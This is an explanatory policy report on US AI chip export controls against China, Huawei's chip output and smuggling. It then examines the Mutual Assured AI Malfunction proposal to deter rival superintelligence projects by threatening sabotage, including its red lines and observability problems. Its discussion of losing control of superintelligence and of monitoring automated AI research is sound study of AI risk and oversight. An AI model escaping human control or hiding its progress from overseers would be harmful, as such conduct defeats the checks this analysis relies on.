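# Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects when chip export controls lose their force

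## Why chip leverage over a rival can run out

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems. The restrictions give Washington chip leverage, the power to reward or punish another state by granting or withholding AI chips or the tools to make them. That power lasts only as long as the other state needs the supplier. If China makes enough good chips of its own, Washington will need another way to restrain a Chinese AI project it fears. One option is to threaten sabotage by warning rivals that it will disrupt dangerous AI projects by cyberattack or physical force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025.

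Such proposals stem from a fear of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might gain a military advantage no rival could counter, or might lose control of it and harm everyone else as well. US regulators use the term more broadly. Under an executive order, they now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A US rule on "SI semiconductors" therefore covers the AI chips on sale today.

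### Compute and the firms that supply it

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training is repetitive arithmetic. A program shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so developers keep buying more of it. The compute used to train leading models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Training one frontier model now takes tens of thousands of chips, and serving its users takes more.

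Because supply grows quickly, a state that cannot buy new chips falls behind even if it keeps all its old ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a buyer bought the same amount of compute in 2026 as in 2024, its share of new supply would have shrunk to about a sixth of its 2024 level.

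A leading AI chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data, and packaging that holds the two very close together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* traces both the logic wafers and the packaging to one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates AI chip design, gets its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90% and counts five countries on the critical path.

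So a handful of governments can close the supply. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. The bureau's rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it can restrict TSMC's output too. It issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. A ban on finished chips hurts the customer fairly soon, but how long it matters depends largely on the ban on memory and machinery, which acts more slowly by making it hard for the customer to build a substitute.

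### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The Shanghai foundry SMIC makes most of the logic dies for the newest Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the previous year as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's sales.

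The company that leads China's chip market is still far from matching Nvidia's total output. Epoch AI compared the two companies in detail, measuring their output in H100-equivalents. This is the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, that would have the same theoretical speed.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
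| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision, Ascend 950 against B300 (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, SMIC's best process against TSMC's for Nvidia's Rubin | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's 2026 output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, and software widens the gap in practice. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Things have improved since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites reports that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of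 V4's training, without specifying which stage.

Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips for 2026, Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 use memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can probably supply. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. SMIC also lacks EUV machines, so it has to build up fine patterns through repeated exposures on older equipment, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI does not expect it to get past a 5-nanometre-class process this decade. Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking layers of logic,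 but its first Ascend chip of that kind is due in 2030.

Other forecasters disagree about the pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still put it at only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, its assumption of 800,000 chips for 2025, double the highest public estimate, may not have been generous, since Epoch AI has since arrived at the same number. Public estimates of Chinese output have been too low before. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China to become independent in AI processors much sooner, in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But Huawei earned that money while US rules were keeping Nvidia's best products away from its customers,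 so the revenue is better evidence of demand than of quality.

Huawei's announcements fit either reading. In September 2026 it said it would launch its next training chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters ahead of the old schedule, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). But Huawei also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

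### Smuggled chips and rented chips

AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, and many have reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume a typical seller handles. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

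In the largest case, a US indictment accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Courts have yet to rule on most such allegations, but trade statistics lend them some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

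Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centers over the internet. US rules generally allowed this until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on remote access took effect. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will supply a significant amount of compute to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau also now requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it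 sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American-owned companies.

It is too early to say how well the rule works. Rented chips do give the supplier one advantage, because someone outside China can switch them off. Export officials can do nothing about a smuggled chip once it is running in a Chinese data center.

### Sales that the supplier approves

A supplier can also give up its leverage. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. The change opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100 with better memory. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive,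 Jensen Huang. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

Washington then approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). All were marked as approved but not shipped. If most of them were H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, they would have given China about as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

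Beijing had its own reasons to limit chip imports. By early March Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s and had reportedly paused production to wait for Chinese import approvals, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, but gave no reason.

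Washington's decision on whether to sell chips to China can matter far more than anything Huawei does in the same year. The Institute for Progress estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China. If Washington approved the B30A, a more powerful chip than the H200, the United States would gain less than four times as much. American policy on such sales has also been erratic. Washington restricted a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and relented in July. It made H200 sales possible in January 2026, then tightened the rules again in November, amid what Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described as divisions within the administration.

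### How much leverage remains in late 2026

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on what they count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which draws on customs records and includes chips made in China, puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates China's share at about an eighth.

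On these figures, China is still short of compute, in large part because of US controls. Smuggling has already reduced US leverage. The US would lose more if China no longer needed foreign chips at all, but according to Epoch AI's detailed modelling, that is unlikely before 2030.

A comparison with Nvidia shows who is ahead, but a state that fears one particular project needs to know whether its rival has enough compute for that project. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had in total at the end of 2025. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is larger than that on paper. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, at least half of what Nvidia ships in 2026. China could concentrate its chips in one project, though it has not come close to doing so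 yet. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and the date at which chip leverage fails depends on that number at least as much as on Huawei's market share. China could stay short for a long time if the requirement keeps rising, but better software could lower it enough that the controls fail while China is still far behind.

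Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a thief leaves a bicycle alone because he could not break the lock. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds, as when a driver stays out of a convenient bus lane because of the fine. A chip embargo works mainly by denial, while a supplier that still sells chips can threaten to stop as a punishment. A state will find it hard to do both, because selling chips freely gives the rival the means to succeed, and once the state withholds all its chips it has none left to threaten to withhold.

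If China could make good enough chips, a Chinese AI project could succeed without imports, and losing them would do it little harm. A rival might still be able to damage the project's data centers, which raises the question of whether a threat of sabotage could replace the lost chip leverage.

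## How a threat of sabotage is meant to deter

The idea of destroying a dangerous data center reached a wide audience two years before MAIM did. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the compute allowed for training, then lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the countries inside it should "be willing to destroy a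 rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Some critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes. He replied two days later that he meant conventional attacks and still opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. But he wanted the signatories to strike even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and offered Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

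Yudkowsky explained his bluntness in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wants the force behind a law to be predictable, so that people can avoid it by obeying. He thinks several wars began because one government misread what another would do. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats tell its government plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down.

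In that example Washington and Beijing are on the same side, but under MAIM they threaten each other, without needing a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They published it in March 2025 as *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would let most AI development continue and reserve the threat for projects that could upset the balance of power. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

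### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the fears that a state might use superintelligence against its rivals or lose control of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents these as a dilemma, since rivals are in danger either way. Rivals therefore don't have to settle whether anyone can control a superintelligence before deciding to oppose one.

How much rival states should fear a controlled superintelligence depends on how large a lead it would give. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 human researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. A state with that advantage might invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them, and might even build missile defences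 good enough to cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of restraint would not help much. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise that the system was for peaceful use.

Some experts doubt that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. The paper adds that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. MAIM also depends on what governments believe, so Beijing would still have a motive for sabotage if it wrongly disagreed with Fearon.

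Hendrycks and Khoja then claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Data centers hold billions of dollars of hardware, they note, and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on better AI.

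These weaknesses may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect large state-backed projects to have much better security than today's companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to act if they have both the motive and the means. Intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. An attack on another country's data centers would break current norms, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments come to see the danger. Norms have changed this much before, since few people in 1930 would have believed that great powers would keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other's cities.

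The threat of sabotage deters because a government that expects rivals to wreck its superintelligence project before completion has less reason to start one. This is deterrence by denial, as with the chip embargo, though here the rival already has the chips.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found a weakness in this step. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defying the threat has further disadvantages. The state would have to spend heavily on hardening its project against attack, which leaves less for research, and by refusing to negotiate it would show its rivals that they had good reason to take stronger measures. They add that the threat would be useful even if it only pushed the state towards less risky methods than fully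 automated research.

This answer works, but it relies on more than deterrence by denial. If sabotage were sure to succeed, a sensible government would not waste money starting a project. But if the project had even a modest chance of surviving, a government that hoped to dominate the world, or feared that someone else would, might accept those odds. Much of the deterrence would then have to come from the threat of "stronger measures", which is closer to punishment.

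### From espionage to open conflict

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder that lets each side back down between steps. The first step is espionage, which does no damage but lets a state find out whether it has anything to fear. Next is covert sabotage, which slows the project while leaving its owners unsure whether anyone attacked them. If that fails, the state can move to overt cyberattacks, then to kinetic attacks, and finally to broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

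In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the target several chances to stop, and it lets an attacker who doesn't know how well the milder methods work try them to find out whether it needs stronger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add a third use. When diplomacy has failed to make clear what a state will not accept, a small attack can do so before a large one becomes necessary.

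Hendrycks does not expect states to escalate very far. In the interview he called kinetic strikes "pretty needless", because states could prepare cyberattacks that would be enough. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Without milder options, a state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

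Abecassis also notes that the top of the ladder works differently from the rest. Attacking the AI project itself is denial, because it makes the project fail, while attacking something else is punishment, which leaves the project running but tries to make the harm of continuing outweigh the benefit. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate.

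### A forecast and a recommendation

In a review of the debate, AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney separates the argument for MAIM into a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that fear of sabotage will stop any state from building superintelligence on its own. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other, and that people should try to bring this about. A reader can accept the descriptive claim and still think the outcome it predicts would be terrible.

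*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the default state of affairs, but Hendrycks qualified this later the same month. He told Lawfare that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he did not think China was discussing anything like it yet. He expected governments to reach the same conclusions once AI became more important to them. The descriptive claim is therefore a prediction about states that take superintelligence seriously. In April 2025, Abecassis reasonably asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls.

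The normative claim comes with a list of measures to make the standoff safer:

- States should agree on an escalation ladder and tie the threat of sabotage to specific national security interests, so that a rival can recognise a limited attack as limited.
- They should keep discussing red lines and revise them as the technology changes.
- They should improve their espionage and their cyberattack capabilities, which would give them better information and an alternative to missiles.
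- They should build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to the shift in nuclear planning from targeting cities to targeting military bases. An attack on a remote site's power supply would not leave a city in the dark.
- They should avoid hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.
- They should introduce transparency and verification, for example by inspecting data centers and tracking where chips are, so that they rely less on spies.

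Several of these measures require a state to leave itself exposed. Hendrycks told Lawfare that American AI companies should not try to make themselves proof against spying by a superpower. He argued that this would take many years, drive away much of their workforce and make the standoff less stable. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let former Cold War opponents fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. But developers would have to keep terrorists out while leaving themselves open to Chinese state spying, because the MAIM strategy also calls for them to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as closely as classified intelligence so that terrorists cannot steal them.

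Whether threatening sabotage is worthwhile depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a US-China war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. The slowdown would buy time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a few strikes to get one, but someone more afraid of nuclear winter would not.

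### Disruption in place of retaliation

Hendrycks told Lawfare that he chose the acronym MAIM largely because it alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. The two standoffs work differently.

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive a first strike and a way to know who launched it. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's AI project before the danger arrives, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack. Identifying the saboteur also matters less, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove which rival was responsible.

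Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to dismiss much of the criticism. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had argued that MAIM could not work as MAD does, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and attacks harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these standards apply to threats of retaliation. They prefer to compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

They call this "preemption", although strategists usually reserve that word for an attack on an enemy who is about to strike. Sabotaging a project months or years before it can produce a dangerous system is a preventive attack, meant to stop a danger expected later. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a project on the verge of superintelligence is already an imminent threat. Whether an attack counts as preemptive therefore depends largely on how close the project is to that point.

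The difference also makes sabotage more tempting to carry out than nuclear retaliation, though the target may hit back. Successful sabotage removes the danger that prompted it, whereas retaliation cannot undo a nuclear attack.

MAIM also requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, whereas nuclear states under MAD protected their missiles so that they could always retaliate. If the projects become too well protected, MAIM fails. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it may not last, but they hope it will hold off a dangerous project "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

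### Where chip controls fit in

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence through the threat of sabotage as one part of a three-part strategy, not as a replacement for chip controls. The other parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips at home.

Chip controls are mainly a tool for nonproliferation. The Center for AI Safety wants governments to track high-end chips, monitor shipments and stop smugglers from supplying unauthorised groups. Hendrycks told Lawfare that the United States and China could cooperate on this, since neither gains from giving terrorists the means to design a biological weapon. A terrorist group may have no data centers to lose and may not care much about survival, so withholding chips from it makes more sense than threatening it. Hendrycks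 applies deterrence to superpowers, which have a great deal to lose and may be able to make their own chips.

The US controls described earlier aim to hold back China itself, so they differ somewhat from those envisioned in the MAIM proposal. Using sabotage to replace lost leverage over China therefore extends that proposal. The two tools also overlap, because Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile chip supply chain among the reasons AI projects are easy to disrupt. If China built its own supply chain, foreign governments could no longer disrupt a Chinese project just by cutting off its chips, and would have to attack something inside China.

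### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely this is by breaking the descriptive claim into three premises and assigning each a probability. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, but the roles could be reversed. He also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

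| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% | Chinese leaders may find such a future too speculative |
| If so, China's attacks delay US AI development by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | US hawks may prevail, or development may continue in hardened data centers |

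Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication is valid even if they are closely related, because each later estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. Such conditional estimates are difficult to make properly. Delaney points out that China is more likely to attack if it expects Washington to give way. If China has attacked, then Washington probably looked ready to back down, and the last estimate has to take that into account.

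Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that MAIM requires all three premises to hold, which is doubtful. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay pointed out that China might sabotage American projects simply to keep up, without fearing for its survival. Washington might also hold back because it expected an attack, so China would never need to make one. Delaney's second premise would then be false even though deterrence had worked. Both possibilities suggest that 25% is too low for the broad claim that fear of sabotage will restrain the United States.

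The 25% figure also fits a narrower outcome than the one Delaney describes. It fits the case where China attacks, the attacks work and the United States gives up. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a six-month delay, and the first two premises together have a probability of 42%.

Small changes in the estimates also change the total a lot. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The reader who raised the point about keeping up chose roughly 90%, 95% and 70%, for a total of about 60%, but counted low-level sabotage as enough. Another reader thought Delaney's 70% was much too high, because elderly party officials would find the danger outlandish and Chinese technology firms would keep assuring them that China was close behind. Delaney's breakdown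 is more useful than his total because it shows where people disagree.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Delaney's premises concern what China and the United States would do. Abecassis asks what any deterrent threat needs in order to work, and draws his answer from established research, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. He illustrates it with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is a large-scale attack on the island, and the threat is military intervention and severe economic penalties. He lists seven conditions:

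1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

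An invasion fleet is hard to hide or mistake for anything else, so the Taiwan case meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Abecassis thinks they are hard for MAIM to meet, and he also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja dispute both points and deny that a red line has to be precise.

The sixth condition is unusually hard to meet because the stakes are so high. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, itself says that a state that wins the race could dominate all the others, and that a state that loses could cease to exist. A delay of a year or two is minor by comparison. But governments often dislike gambling, and Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing an enormous investment, or of starting a war, might deter a cautious leader even if the possible gain were larger. A leader convinced that a rival was about to win might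 take the risk anyway.

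## What would trigger an attack, and whether a rival could see it

The first three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line, the act or threshold that triggers a response. Whether MAIM can meet them depends largely on where states draw that line.

### Fully automated AI research as a red line

The main candidate for a trigger is fully automated AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI only assists, and notes that even a tenfold speedup from full automation would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Drawing the line there makes sense because full automation might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and because ordinary commercial AI would be left alone. Hendrycks also expects the process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice it and intervene.

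Companies are gradually automating their research. In September 2026, the American developer Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Just below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90%, Reuters reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one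 time. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

By the strict definition, Anthropic had not reached the red line. But there is no clear threshold between 26% and 50% or 95%, and a company might get most of the speed of full automation while a few people still approved the plans. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. A company that automates its work for ordinary commercial reasons leaves much the same evidence as a government that is deliberately approaching the line.

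Even people with inside access struggle to say when a developer has crossed a threshold. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, checked Anthropic's August risk report against internal data. It agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. If that happens, a developer could gain much of its lead before reaching the red line.

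One response is to move the line earlier, to the abilities that would make automated research possible. Abecassis doubts this would work. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so an early line would catch a lot of commercial work. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance. Abecassis would rather draw the line at something physical, such as chip plants or large concentrations of compute.

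### What a foreign government could observe

Anthropic based its 26% estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. A foreign government would have to steal that kind of material to make a similar estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most companies, where spies would only need to get into staff phones or messages.

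A rival would find the evidence harder to interpret than to obtain. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Public test scores are no substitute because they measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up building the next one, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains.

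*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, describes four problems with watching a rival's progress. One is that chips, compute and data centers are the easiest things to watch but are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. Arnold's example is R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it for far less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is decent evidence that US intelligence can miss a Chinese advance in algorithms. But the surprise didn't last, because DeepSeek published R1, whereas a government with a secret project would keep its advance quiet.

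Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that would last minutes, hours or days. Abecassis likewise thinks waiting for fully automated research leaves almost no margin for error, since an AI that writes software on its own may be only a short step from one that builds a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, getting from automated research to superintelligence takes months to years. But the useful warning would be shorter. If the process took nine months and spies spotted it in the sixth, a government would have three months to check the evidence, decide and act.

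A rival would have many places to watch, too. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, and several more in Europe. He thinks China has the easier job, because Western companies guard their secrets badly. American spies can learn something from the many models that Chinese companies publish, but those companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. Washington would therefore probably know less about Chinese projects than Beijing knows about American ones, so the standoff would not be fully mutual.

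The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself provoke the other side. The same break-in can reveal both how far a rival has got and how to catch up, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder wanted. Both governments would also have good reason to understate their progress, since a project that looks harmless is less likely to be sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the problem, but it doesn't help an official decide whether the evidence justifies an attack.

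### How often an alarm would be false

Arnold warns of two opposite mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing scheme, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might fail to notice a powerful new model design and do nothing. Invented but reasonable numbers can illustrate how common the first mistake could be.

Suppose a state assesses 1,000 rival projects, of which 50 (5%) have crossed the red line. Its intelligence services detect 80% of those, which gives 40 correct alarms. They also wrongly flag 10% of the 950 harmless projects, which gives 95 false alarms. The services judge nearly nine in ten projects correctly, but only about 30% of their alarms are correct because harmless projects are so much more common.

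Now suppose the state attacks after every alarm, and half of its attacks work. It would launch 135 attacks to stop 20 dangerous projects. If H is the harm averted by stopping a dangerous project, C the cost of an attack (including any retaliation), p the chance that an alarm is correct and s the chance that an attack works, then attacking is worthwhile only if

p × s × H > C

With p at 40/135 and s at one half, H has to be more than 6.75 times C. Other assumptions give very different answers:

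| Assumption changed | Share of alarms that are correct | H must exceed C by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.75 |
| Services detect every dangerous project | 34% | 5.8 |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% | 2.5 |
| Only 1% of projects are dangerous | 7% | 27 |
| 20% of projects are dangerous | 67% | 3 |
| State waits for a second, independent alarm | 77% | 2.6 |

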